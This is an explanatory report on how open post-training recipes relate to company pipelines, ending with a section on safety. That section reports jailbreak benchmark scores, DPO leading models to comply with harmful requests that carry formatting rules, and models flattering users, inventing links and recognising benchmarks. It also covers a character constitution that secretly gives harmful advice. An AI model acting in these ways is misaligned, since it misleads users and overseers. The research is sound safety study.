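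Meta's learning rate was 20 times higher than Zephyr's, and NVIDIA's $\beta$ was at least 33 times smaller. Meta used the same $\beta$ as Zephyr, but that value was also the default in the DPO paper. Good settings depend on model size, batch size and the optimizer, so a company that started from Zephyr's recipe might still have ended up with different numbers. The table only makes it unlikely that Meta or NVIDIA adopted the recipe unchanged.

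### Open data and tests inside company pipelines

There is better evidence that companies used public data and benchmarks. NVIDIA modeled its method for generating prompts partly on UltraChat, the dataset behind Zephyr's SFT stage. It also took prompts from ShareGPT and from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. NVIDIA used Mixtral Instruct to generate the first round of training answers, partly because the model's license permitted this.

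RewardBench directly affected how NVIDIA built Nemotron-4's preference data. In early versions, NVIDIA used a prompted language model to choose between answers. On RewardBench's Chat Hard category, this approach picked the better answer 54 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for NVIDIA's own reward model, and NVIDIA then switched to the reward model. But NVIDIA also found existing public datasets increasingly inadequate, and it generated over 98 percent of its SFT and preference training data with its own pipeline.

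Microsoft took the prompts for Phi-4's second DPO round from public instruction datasets and added some on safety. GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Phi-4 answered them, and GPT-4o scored the answers for accuracy, style and detail. This produced about 850,000 pairs. The procedure closely resembles UltraFeedback's, but Microsoft doesn't credit UltraFeedback for it. Many groups were using AI judges by then, so the resemblance alone doesn't prove a connection.

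Apple's 2024 models drew on methods from other companies. According to Interconnects, Apple selected answers much as Meta did and graded them on separate qualities, as in NVIDIA's HelpSteer. Its reinforcement learning algorithm built on work from Cohere, which had revived RLOO.

Open groups have also used company data. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese project, describes models trained with SFT and then DPO. The SFT data includes examples from NVIDIA's published post-training dataset, and LLM-jp has released its own preference data.

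### Three explanations

**Open recipes may have shown companies that a method worked.** This would explain why none of the companies in the table reported using DPO before Zephyr came out, and it fits Mistral's case particularly well. Open models may also have put pressure on companies without supplying their methods. In Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025), Lambert guesses that Meta improved the post-training of Llama 3.3 "likely in response to other open releases". Llama 3.3 came out in December 2024, shortly after Tülu 3, but the releases he had in mind could include Qwen2.5.

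The date a company started using DPO could help show whether it took the method from an open recipe. A company already getting good results with DPO in the summer of 2023, before Zephyr's release, had adopted it without Zephyr's influence. An open recipe is a more likely cause if the company started that November. Dated training logs or code histories would settle the question, but no company has published them.

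**Companies chose the method independently because it was simple and scaled well.** Meta gives this reason and says it tested the alternative. The changes NVIDIA, Alibaba and Microsoft made also show that they ran their own experiments. In 2024, Lambert thought companies chose algorithms mostly for simplicity because their teams were still fairly new. He expected PPO-like methods to be capable of better results.

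If he was right, companies should have relied less on DPO as they got better at reinforcement learning, and they did. By Llama 4, Meta had reduced DPO to a light final stage for "corner cases" in the quality of the model's answers. Timbers says that nearly all leading recipes except Olmo 3 dropped DPO after DeepSeek-R1. Lambert's explanation is that DPO helps most when SFT on other models' answers has left flaws, and that companies with a cleaner process have fewer flaws to fix. Timbers suspects that fashion was also a reason, since NVIDIA reported large gains from a traditional RLHF stage in a recent Nemotron model.

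However, companies wrote their reasons after the fact, and a team can discover a method through an open model and then keep it because it is simple. To rule out outside influence, we would need records of how a company first came to consider DPO, since internal comparisons with PPO would show only why the company kept it.

**Open recipes mainly copied what companies had disclosed.** The Tülu 3 paper partly supports this, as it describes combining "partial details from proprietary methods" with new techniques and academic research. Lambert, its first author, later said that much of the work was an attempt to beat Llama 3's post-training results. He said Ai2 used three clear stages instead of Meta's complicated process because it couldn't build as large an organization.

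Open recipes can't have copied DPO from these companies, because Zephyr and Tülu 2 used it before any of the companies had described using it. For Tülu 3's preference data, Ai2 adapted UltraFeedback's public procedure. But copying does explain much of the history of rejection sampling and AI feedback, which open groups learned from papers by OpenAI and Anthropic. Lambert and colleagues don't list which proprietary details they used in Tülu 3. A record of when they made each decision about each component, and which document they relied on, would show how much of Tülu 3 came from companies.

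For DPO, the most plausible account combines the first two explanations. The Stanford paper and the open models that followed made the method credible, and companies kept it because it did well in their own tests. The open models probably influenced Mistral more than Meta. Meta had the money and staff to compare methods itself, and its version of DPO depended on a steady supply of new human comparisons that no open recipe had.

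### What the largest labs don't disclose

This evidence comes almost entirely from companies that release open weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about how they post-train their strongest models. Timbers suggested that some large labs may not need the kind of preference data that Olmo 3 used, and Lambert added, "Or they don't tell us."

The companies that publish are probably the ones most influenced by open research. Their engineers release models on the same websites as open researchers, use many of the same datasets and compare results on the same benchmarks. A survey limited to these companies is likely to overstate how much open recipes influenced the whole industry.

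OpenAI's clearest public connection with DPO is preference fine-tuning, a service it sold to customers. The code change *feat(api): new o1 and GPT-4o models + preference fine-tuning* (2024) on GitHub added it to the company's programming library on December 17, 2024. On the same day, Microsoft (2024) described a version for GPT-4o models on its own cloud platform, at the same price as SFT.

OpenAI's guide to the service recommends DPO for matters of judgment, such as giving messages the right tone or focusing a summary on the right things. It advises customers to run SFT on their preferred answers first, the order that had worked for Zephyr. The guide links to the original paper by Rafailov and colleagues as its source for the method.

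OpenAI's DPO fine-tuning service shows that the company considered the method useful enough to sell, but not that it trained its own models with it. DPO is convenient for customers because it needs only a file of preference pairs, whereas a good reward model would be much harder for them to supply. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) lists DPO as one of three options, alongside SFT and reinforcement fine-tuning.

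OpenAI has since closed its fine-tuning platform to new users, and eligible existing customers can start training jobs only until January 6, 2027. The closure also covers the other fine-tuning methods, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI rejected DPO in particular.

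## How far do open recipes trail frontier labs, and in what?

In 2024, companies and open groups used mostly the same methods. Since then, companies have moved to reinforcement learning on much longer agent tasks, in which a model runs commands, searches the web or edits code over many steps. Frontier labs publish too little for anyone to measure the gap directly, so the evidence comes from outside estimates, the reports of companies that release open weights, and the open projects' own results.

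### Money and staff

In an early 2025 post on Interconnects, Lambert roughly estimated total post-training costs for several models. He guessed that Meta had spent far less than $1 million on the first LLaMA, $10 million to $20 million on Llama 2 and more than $50 million on Llama 3.1. He put Tülu 3, for which Ai2 bought no human data, at more than $1 million. The Llama figures are based mainly on staff and data costs, and for Llama 3.1 he assumed a post-training team of about 200 people. He had earlier estimated that Llama 2's preference data alone cost as much as this later total for the model, so the estimates are reliable to little more than an order of magnitude.

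Meta spent perhaps 50 times as much as Ai2, yet Ai2 reported better average scores for Tülu 3 than for Meta's chat versions of Llama 3.1. Catching up was much cheaper than going first because Ai2 could start from Meta's base models and get training answers from GPT-4o.

Open projects are still small. Marin, a project of the nonprofit Open Athena, publishes its code, data and experiments as it works. It grew from one full-time employee to ten in about a year, according to the *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026), and those ten also handle pretraining.

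### Compute

SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimates how OpenAI and Anthropic together divide their computing power. In the chart that Lambert showed in November 2026, post-training's share rises from 5 percent in the first quarter of 2024 to 55 percent in the last quarter of 2026, while pretraining's share falls from 67 to 7 percent. The figures for the later quarters are estimates. Both companies also had far more chips by 2026, so their post-training compute must have grown much more than elevenfold.

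Longer tasks are one reason open recipes trail frontier labs. Lambert's slides include Microsoft's figures for a million rollouts (complete attempts at a task) from one day of a training run.

| Type of task | Median duration | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Competitive programming | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
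| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

*Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an open recipe from Ai2 and the University of Washington for training agents that work in a computer's command line. A standard run has 500 steps, each with 32 attempts at each of eight tasks, for a total of 128,000 attempts. It takes one to two days on eight H100 machines, six of which only generate attempts. The recipe stops an attempt after 64 tool calls, far fewer than the 249 turns of a typical software task at Microsoft.

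An agent also needs a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where it can try things without damaging anything. Ivison and colleagues calculate that renting sandboxes for one run would cost about $3,150, or 2.5 cents per attempt. Because a project needs many runs, they built their own system instead. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a platform that manages hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once.

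Grading adds to the cost of training when no program can check the result. For such tasks, DeepSeek no longer trains a separate reward model. Instead, the model being trained writes an assessment of each attempt against a rubric, and DeepSeek also uses reinforcement learning to improve these assessments.

In post-training, small groups can't easily make up for a lack of compute by experimenting on small models. Hall says Marin can predict the pretraining results of models 300 times larger to within 0.2 percent, but post-training has no comparable public method. In *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (2026), Lambert lists scaling laws for reinforcement learning among the field's most neglected questions.

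### Why tasks are scarcer than text

Pretraining data was largely there for the taking, because people had spent decades putting books, code and arguments online for other reasons. In *There is no posttraining data commons* (2026), Hall argues that nothing similar exists for post-training, which consumes tasks instead of documents. A task for reinforcement learning has four parts:

- a **world** that returns to the same starting state for every attempt
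- an **intent**, which states what the agent should achieve
- **tools** for acting on the world
- a **grader** that judges the result

Software comes closest to supplying all four. A code repository at a particular date is the world, a bug report records the intent, the tools are a programmer's usual ones, and the project's tests can serve as the grader. But most recorded work is unusable. SWE-bench, a test of software repair, started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 Python projects. Only 11,407 had been accepted, were linked to a reported issue and changed a test. About 80 percent of those would not run properly in a recreation of the old software, which left 2,294 tasks, or roughly one in 40 of the original pull requests.

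OpenAI paid 93 developers to review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and they flagged more than two-thirds for problems such as vague instructions or unfair tests. The company kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, but a later audit found that about a sixth of those were also broken.

Companies have automated much of this work. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, lists 120,000 coding tasks, 150,000 search tasks and 50,000 general tool-use tasks. Xiaomi's system for rebuilding old software succeeded 70 percent of the time across eight programming languages.

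Public tasks are less scarce in software than Hall's example suggests. The public dataset SWE-Smith has 59,000 tasks, though Ivison and colleagues found that 95 percent of them were software engineering. Hall's argument is stronger for other kinds of work, where usually nobody has saved the starting state or written a test.

Language models can now write tasks too. TMax used Gemini 3 Pro to write the instructions, files and tests for 13,565 command-line tasks in nine fields. A second model judged that 76.4 percent of the tasks had tests too weak to enforce a correct solution, and that 10.9 percent gave away the answer in their files. Training on the original tasks raised a model's score on Terminal-Bench Lite, a set of command-line problems, from 49.4 to 59.8 percent. Training on the repaired tasks instead raised it to 65.6 percent.

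The team also had the 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen 3.5 9B, generate and repair 3,100 tasks on its own. Training on these tasks raised its score to 62.0 percent, so a group doesn't necessarily need a stronger model to write its training tasks. Ivison and colleagues suggest that setting a problem can be easier than solving it, as with a sudoku.

Publishing more tasks will not close the gap by itself, because companies can use them too. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA drew software problems from public collections including SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym. It also took about 21,700 web research examples from the public OpenResearcher dataset, after removing those without clear permission for commercial use. It then worked with data vendors on harder problems that take 50 to 100 searches each.

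### Training many specialists and merging them

The main new method of 2026 is multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). A company first trains separate specialists, for example in mathematics, coding and web search. It then trains one general model, the student, to combine their skills. The student writes its own answer to a prompt, the system picks the specialist for that subject, and the specialist's probabilities show which of the student's tokens it would have been more or less likely to choose. In the simplest version, each token $y_t$ gets the advantage

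$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_{T(x)}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{T(x)}$ is the specialist for prompt $x$, and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. Suppose the student picked a token to which it gave a probability of 50 percent. If the specialist gives that token 80 percent, the advantage is $\ln 1.6 = +0.47$, and training makes the token more likely. If the specialist gives it only 10 percent, the advantage is $-1.61$, and training makes it less likely.

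The sum of these advantages, averaged over the student's answers, is the negative of the KL divergence between student and specialist. RLHF uses the KL divergence from a reference model only as a penalty, but here the reference is replaced by a better model, the specialist, and the divergence can be the whole objective.

GRPO gives a coding attempt with hundreds of turns a single score, while MOPD scores every token. With MOPD, the student can also learn from problems it always fails, and it needs only one answer per prompt. *Motif 3* (2026) describes this setup with seven specialists.

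Companies adopted MOPD partly because large mixed training runs had become hard to balance. According to NVIDIA's report, as the number of subjects grows, each contributes only a few examples to a batch. Lambert and Timbers write that combining reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and agent tasks in one run eventually improves some skills at the expense of others, whereas separate teams can train specialist models in parallel.

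Xiaomi's results are good but uneven. The student beat its best teacher on eight of 12 tests. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, its score rose from 89.3 to 94.1 percent, slightly above the teacher's 93.9. On SWE-bench Verified, it rose from 67.8 to 73.4, just below the teacher's 74.2. But on BrowseComp, a test of web research, the student closed only 2.9 points of its 9.2-point gap with the teacher, and its creative writing score fell by 3.9. Xiaomi's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every domain is therefore too broad.

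The details still vary. DeepSeek compares the student and specialist over the whole vocabulary at each position, because scoring only the chosen token made training noisy and often unstable. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same comparison with twelve specialists. NVIDIA reports in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) that some test scores peaked within a few steps and then declined.

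Not every developer uses it. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose post-training ends with ordinary RLVR. *GLM-5* (2026) is a borderline case because the final stage distills from the model's own earlier checkpoints to recover skills it had since lost.

| Model | Developer | MOPD? | How the recipe combines skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Xiaomi | Yes | About six specialists |
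| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | Yes | More than ten specialists |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA | Yes | More than ten specialists, in two rounds |
| Solar Open 2 | Upstage | Yes | Twelve specialists |
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies | Yes | Seven specialists |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | NVIDIA | Yes | Specialists in two stages |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | Partly | Successive reinforcement learning stages, then distillation from earlier checkpoints |
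| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | Not mentioned | SFT, then joint reinforcement learning |
| Mellum 2 | JetBrains | No | SFT, then RLVR |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Microsoft | No | SFT on three specialists' answers, then more reinforcement learning |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | NVIDIA | No | No distillation from specialists |

Lambert's slides also name the latest GPT models as users of the method, but give no source for this.

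These companies published MOPD's formulas and many of its settings, so an open group would find it harder to obtain the teachers than the method. Since Alpaca, open recipes have saved money by using a stronger outside model, but *MOPD* (2026) suggests that such models can't easily serve as its teachers. When the researchers replaced their own mathematics specialist with a larger, stronger Qwen model, training became unstable, and with one version of the loss it collapsed after about 18 steps.

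The formula suggests why. If the student gives a token 50 percent and an unfamiliar teacher gives it 0.01 percent, the advantage is −8.5, enough to outweigh the rest of the answer. In the second stage for Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA limits such penalties to about −0.22. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) offers another remedy for teachers that come from separate pipelines, which is to do a little SFT before distillation. The study merges five specialists that share a base model, and it promises to release the specialists, the student and the training code. The release would give other groups teachers to experiment with.

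### Where open projects stood in late 2026

Marin's Snowball, released in October 2026, has 67 billion parameters but uses only about 2 billion for each token. Feuer, who works on Marin's post-training, estimates in *Post-Training in the Open* (2026) that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. It performs about as well as GPT-OSS, which OpenAI released in August 2025, almost 15 months before Snowball. Across the benchmarks Marin chose, Snowball's average rank was 8.13 and GPT-OSS's was 8.93 (lower is better), a difference well within the margin of error.

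This estimate comes from Snowball's makers, who also chose the tests. It understates the gap with frontier labs, whose best models are much larger and mostly closed. When Marin adjusted for training compute, Snowball ranked first in its group, though not by a statistically significant margin. That would suggest much of its lag comes from having less compute, but Feuer calls the science behind such adjustments immature.

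Snowball's development was less orderly than the three stages of Tülu 3, and Feuer compares it to a hedge maze, with "dead ends, and ambiguous signal". The released model descends from 14 post-trained versions, which Marin produced with SFT, RLVR, a preference method called final-token preference optimization, and merging. The project made more than 100 versions in all and published how each one was made.

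TMax shows what an open recipe can add to a company's model. It started from Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, which Alibaba had already post-trained. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

| Starting model | Before TMax | After TMax |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 15.5 | 24.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 20.5 | 29.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 43.6 | 43.9 |

On the earlier version 2.0, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 33 percent, ahead of Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Its gains extended beyond the command line, since its score on AIME problems rose from 72.2 to 93.3 percent when it could use the same tools. But the recipe did not measurably improve the largest and strongest model, Qwen 3.6, which Ivison and colleagues think was already too good for easy gains. They also found that SFT on existing public datasets could lower Qwen 3.5's scores by as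 much as 10 points, though the same data had helped the older Qwen 3. Public data that helped one generation of company models can be worse than the data the next generation was already trained on.

*OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on data and starts from the older Qwen 3. It reports more than 100 experiments testing which examples of agent work make good SFT data. The source of the tasks mattered most. Across 95 ways of obtaining tasks, the same 8-billion-parameter model scored between 0.4 and 10.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

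A stronger model was not always a better teacher. Of the five teachers compared, GPT-5.3-Codex did best on the benchmarks, but its examples produced the worst student. The open-weight GLM 4.7 produced the best student on average. Using open-weight models as teachers is therefore still a good option for SFT, though it is harder with MOPD.

A 32-billion-parameter model trained on 100,000 examples averaged 44.8 percent on seven agent benchmarks, compared with 40.9 for the best earlier model with open data, from NVIDIA. It solved 26.2 percent of Terminal-Bench 2.0, less than the much smaller TMax model, which was helped by starting from a newer Qwen. Raoof and colleagues tried reinforcement learning only at 8 billion parameters because they lacked the compute for larger models. Their longest run used 24 A100 chips for about 46 hours. At that size, SFT on 10,000 examples followed by reinforcement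 learning on 5,000 tasks did about as well as SFT on 100,000 examples (27.9 versus 27.4 percent).

### Could open groups catch up again?

Open recipes have narrowed the gap with frontier labs before, with AI feedback in 2023 and the reproductions of DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. At the start of 2024, Lambert predicted that open post-training would not match GPT-4. A year later he still thought so, but was far more optimistic. He now says that complete, frontier-level post-training is becoming inaccessible the way pretraining was in early 2023, but calls the problem "solvable" with enough funding and commitment. He has a stake in that funding because he runs Trillium Labs, a new nonprofit for post-training research.

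Pretraining is an encouraging precedent. Ai2 later released Olmo 3 with all its pretraining data, and in November 2026 Marin finished pretraining a 535-billion-parameter model on 18 trillion tokens (Dial, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, 2026). But Marin's run depended on computing power donated by the foundation of Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, and Lori Huang (Open Athena, *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*, 2026).

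Software has improved as well. ByteDance and NVIDIA have published their reinforcement learning libraries, verl and NeMo RL. Marin built its system from two other public tools, SkyRL for training and Harbor for running agents, and NVIDIA used Harbor to generate training data for Nemotron 3 Ultra. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes Ai2's newest release, open code for training models with up to around a trillion parameters. Ai2 is using it for the next Olmo.

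Feuer, however, considers open reinforcement learning frameworks immature compared with those of frontier labs, and says some newer companies publish weaker versions of the frameworks they use themselves. Ivison and colleagues ran into this problem when many of their runs collapsed after about 300 steps. Making their sandboxes more reliable was sometimes enough to keep training stable for 1,000 steps.

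Open groups can probably close the gap in tasks and software soonest, because one good release helps everyone and models can now do much of the work. The gap in compute is harder to close. AI feedback was a cheap substitute for human labels, but nobody has found a cheap substitute for hour-long attempts by a large model. Marin's new model uses 23 billion parameters for each token, compared with Snowball's 2 billion, so generating the same number of training attempts would take roughly 11 times as much computation.

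## What did open recipes do for safety, and what did they leave out?

Early open recipes ignored safety, and later ones mostly limited it to training models to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Frontier labs have described broader methods, such as training a model on written principles, but few open projects have tried to reproduce them. Open recipes did help safety research by making their data and intermediate models public, which let outsiders find out why a model had become less safe.

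### From Zephyr to Tülu 3

Tunstall and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they wanted Zephyr to be helpful and had not considered whether it would produce harmful answers or illegal advice. Zephyr learned entirely from other models' outputs, and they thought model-generated safety examples would be harder to prepare.

A year later, Ai2 prepared such examples for Tülu 3. About 111,000 of the 939,000 SFT prompts concerned safety or other reasons not to comply. Many were jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Others were harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, which helped keep the model from refusing too much. A smaller set covered requests that need care for other reasons, such as leaving out necessary information.

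When Lambert and colleagues left out the safety data, the 8-billion-parameter SFT model's safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while its other eleven scores fell by only about half a point on average. Teaching the model to refuse therefore had little effect on its other abilities. Leaving out WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots, raised the safety score to 95.2. Real conversations seem to have made the model slightly more willing to help with harmful requests. Votes from Chatbot Arena had done the same to a much greater degree.

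### The safest version came early

Tülu 3's safety score is the average of six tests, all judged by WildGuard, an Ai2 model that classifies answers as refusals or compliance. The table compares the 8-billion-parameter model after each training stage with Meta's chat model built on the same base.

| Test | Main content | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Direct harmful requests | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.7 | 82.8 |
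| XSTest | Harmful requests and harmless lookalikes | 90.4 | 92.4 | 93.3 | 92.7 |
| WildGuardTest | Direct and disguised requests | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.5 | 86.2 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 13 kinds of jailbreak | 95.8 | 87.0 | 85.5 | 78.8 |
| Do-Anything-Now | Harmful requests inside jailbreak templates | 88.3 | 69.7 | 62.0 | 45.0 |
| WildJailbreakTest | Disguised harmful requests and harmless lookalikes | 86.7 | 81.1 | 78.8 | 65.6 |
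| Average | | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 75.2 |

The final model still scored much higher than Meta's, but it had lost 7.6 points since SFT. More than half of that loss came from the Do-Anything-Now jailbreak test. The model still refused nearly all direct harmful requests but became easier to trick. Its XSTest score rose, possibly because it refused fewer harmless requests.

Tülu 3's safety lead over Meta's Llama depends on model size. At 70 billion parameters, Tülu 3 scored 88.3 on the safety tests and Llama scored 76.5, although Llama did better on Do-Anything-Now (80.0 versus 67.7). At 405 billion, they were nearly tied, at 86.7 and 86.8. Two of the tests come from the same Ai2 projects as most of Tülu 3's safety training data. Ai2 removed overlapping prompts, but similar phrasing may still have helped Tülu 3.

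Olmo 3 shows a similar pattern. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve public checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model on two sets of harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of final answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 judged unsafe.

| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0 | 35.4 |
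| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct, final | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think, final | 7.6 | 15.3 |

DPO raised the unsafe rate in both versions. Reinforcement learning then lowered it on SORRY-Bench, but neither final model was as safe as the Instruct model after SFT. The RL-Zero models, which skipped SFT, gave unsafe answers to between 10.3 and 55.7 percent of SORRY-Bench requests, depending on their training tasks.

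The reasoning model was less safe than the Instruct model, but the two had different training data, so reasoning may not be the cause. Alibaba's Qwen3 offers a cleaner comparison because users can switch its reasoning on and off. Switching it on raised the unsafe rate by 1.7 to 9.1 points across the four sizes tested, though the increase for the largest model was not statistically significant.

### Tracing the damage to individual pairs

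Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, looked for the cause of this loss. Its *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, 2026) compared OLMo 2 7B before and after DPO. Both versions refused plain harmful requests, such as one for a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the request also set a word limit or another rule for the answer, the DPO version often complied. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter model.

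To find the training data responsible, they used the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. For 150 such prompts, they subtracted the activations for the SFT model's refusal from those for the DPO model's harmful answer, and averaged the results to get a direction representing the unwanted change. They then computed the difference in activations between the chosen and rejected answers in each of the 378,000 preference pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched that direction.

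In the top-ranked pairs, the chosen answer complied with a questionable request and the rejected answer refused. Xiao and Aranguri then changed the data, reran DPO and tested the new models on 120 prompts that each contained a harmful request and a formatting rule.

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful answers | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 pairs | 63% | None found in mathematics, instruction following or refusal of harmless requests |
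| Swap chosen and rejected in those pairs | 78% | Slightly worse at school mathematics |
| Leave out the worst four of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% | None found in school mathematics |

Changing the data and retraining reduced the problem, so the data caused much of it. Once the direction was known, the ranking cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $500 for having GPT-5-mini rate the pairs.

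The five top-ranked pairs are milder than the phrase "harmful requests" suggests. They include a poem mocking a public figure's looks and several crude comic stories. At the other end of the ranking, one chosen answer was a refusal to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television program. The model was therefore trained on examples that contradicted one another about when to refuse.

The way Ai2 labels preference pairs may explain some of this. OLMo 2 followed the Tülu 3 recipe, which kept UltraFeedback's four rating criteria, none of which covers safety. The recipe also included about 65,000 instructions with added rules such as word limits. If a harmful request asked for exactly 50 words, an answer that helped in 50 words could earn full marks for following instructions, while a refusal could not. Xiao and Aranguri did not test this explanation.

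### Predicting the damage before training

Goodfire's next study, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), looked for such problems before training, using Dolci, the preference data for Olmo 3. The researchers broke the model's activations down into features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts, and measured which features were stronger in chosen answers than in rejected ones. They expected DPO to strengthen those features.

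Across groups of features, the predictions explained about 90 percent of the variation in how much the model changed. Predictions tied to a particular kind of prompt were less accurate, at 58 percent. The tests used prompts from Dolci itself, so accuracy on unfamiliar requests could be lower.

The method flagged preference pairs in Dolci that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. After DPO, Olmo and Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters did refuse fewer harmful requests. They also refused fewer harmless ones, so part of the loss in safety came from a general shift toward compliance. Someone who measured only refusals of harmless requests would have seen this shift as an improvement.

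Bhalla and colleagues tried several remedies. The most consistent was reward shaping, which subtracts a penalty from the reward $r(x,y)$ during training:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\, s(x,y)$$

Here $s(x,y)$ measures how strongly an answer shows the unwanted behavior, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If complying with a harmful request adds 0.3 to an answer's reward, a penalty of 0.3 cancels this incentive, and a penalty of 0.6 turns it into an equally strong incentive to refuse. Removing bad pairs can at most eliminate the incentive to comply. Across four models, reward shaping was the only remedy that fairly consistently increased refusal of harmful requests without also increasing refusal of harmless ones.

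Narrower problems were harder to fix. DPO also led the model to flatter users who proposed physics theories, write more questionable fan fiction, invent web links on sensitive topics, and recognize which benchmark a question came from. The best remedy for each reduced the behavior on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. The fan fiction behavior still increased after the researchers removed matching pairs, and they then found a larger group of similar examples in the SFT data. Benchmark recognition matters for every score in this section, because a model that recognizes a benchmark could behave differently in ordinary use.

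Ai2 described this work in September 2026 as a benefit of its open releases. Ai2 has an interest in saying so, but the experiments clearly depended on those releases, because Goodfire needed the individual preference pairs, the checkpoint from before DPO and the settings for retraining. Leon Bergen, a Goodfire researcher, said that "we didn't have to guess which parts of the pipeline contributed". Nobody outside Meta could do the same for Llama 3, because its preference data is private.

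Publishing the data did not lead to a quick fix, however. In November 2024, the Tülu 3 report showed that safety dropped after DPO, and the same problem returned in OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.

### Where else checkpoints helped

Other researchers have used intermediate checkpoints to study how models acquire values. *Where do LLM values come from* includes a case study of Olmo's values throughout post-training. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that SFT largely sets a model's stances on value questions and that DPO on common datasets barely changes them, because the chosen and rejected answers express similar values. When artificial pairs differed more in values, preference training could override the stances set by SFT. These findings are compatible with Goodfire's results, since two answers can express similar values even if one helps with a request and the other refuses.

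Tracing behavior to individual examples works less well for SFT. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* started from an Olmo checkpoint that had not yet gone through SFT. It scored 25,000 SFT examples by their likely contribution to various behaviors, removed the top-scoring ones, retrained the model, and compared the result with removing examples at random. Many behaviors reappeared even when the model trained only on coding or reasoning examples. Refusal was the main exception, so Goodfire may have chosen one of the easier behaviors to trace.

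### What a refusal score leaves out

A model can score well on all six of Tülu 3's safety tests and still mislead its users. The tests measure whether it helps with a request, not whether it admits mistakes, reports its own actions truthfully or expresses suitable doubt. TruthfulQA, elsewhere in the suite, covers only common misconceptions. None of the tests would detect a model that behaved well under observation while pursuing an undisclosed aim.

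They also don't cover harm that nobody requested. An agent asked to tidy a code repository might delete someone's work or use a password it finds there. Refusing would be wrong because the request is harmless, and the harm would come from what the model does many steps later. This gap matters more as open recipes are increasingly used to train agents.

Latif and colleagues point out that a reasoning model can write dangerous instructions in its reasoning and then refuse in its final answer. A company can hide the reasoning from its customers, but anyone who runs an open model can usually read it.

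### Constitutional AI and character training

Two of Anthropic's methods aim at a wider range of behavior. One is Constitutional AI, which has two stages. In the first, a model criticized its own answers using written principles and rewrote them, and developers trained it on the revisions. In the second, a model's judgments replaced human labels for harmlessness. Open recipes widely adopted AI labels, but UltraFeedback and its successors mostly used them to rate helpfulness and accuracy.

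Anthropic later used Constitutional AI in character training, which is meant to give an assistant traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. The company has not disclosed the full procedure. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first open version. Lambert is a co-author, as is Evan Hubinger of Anthropic.

They wrote 11 constitutions, each with about ten first-person statements describing a character. Some characters were mainly styles, such as sarcastic or poetic. Others involved values, including one that puts the flourishing of humanity first and one that secretly gives harmful advice. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to adopt each character in two stages:

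1. A stronger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts while playing the character. DPO used these as the chosen answers and the original model's ordinary answers as the rejected ones.
2. The resulting model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself. The researchers then fine-tuned it on this text.

In one test of whether the character was more than an act, the original model answered a question in its usual style, and a trained model then continued the conversation. A classifier tried to identify the character from the trained model's answer. For Llama, the classifier's accuracy score (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.79 after the first stage and 0.95 after the second. The other two models improved by similar amounts. When users told the models to stop role-playing, the trained models also kept their characters more reliably than models that were only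 given a description of the character in the prompt.

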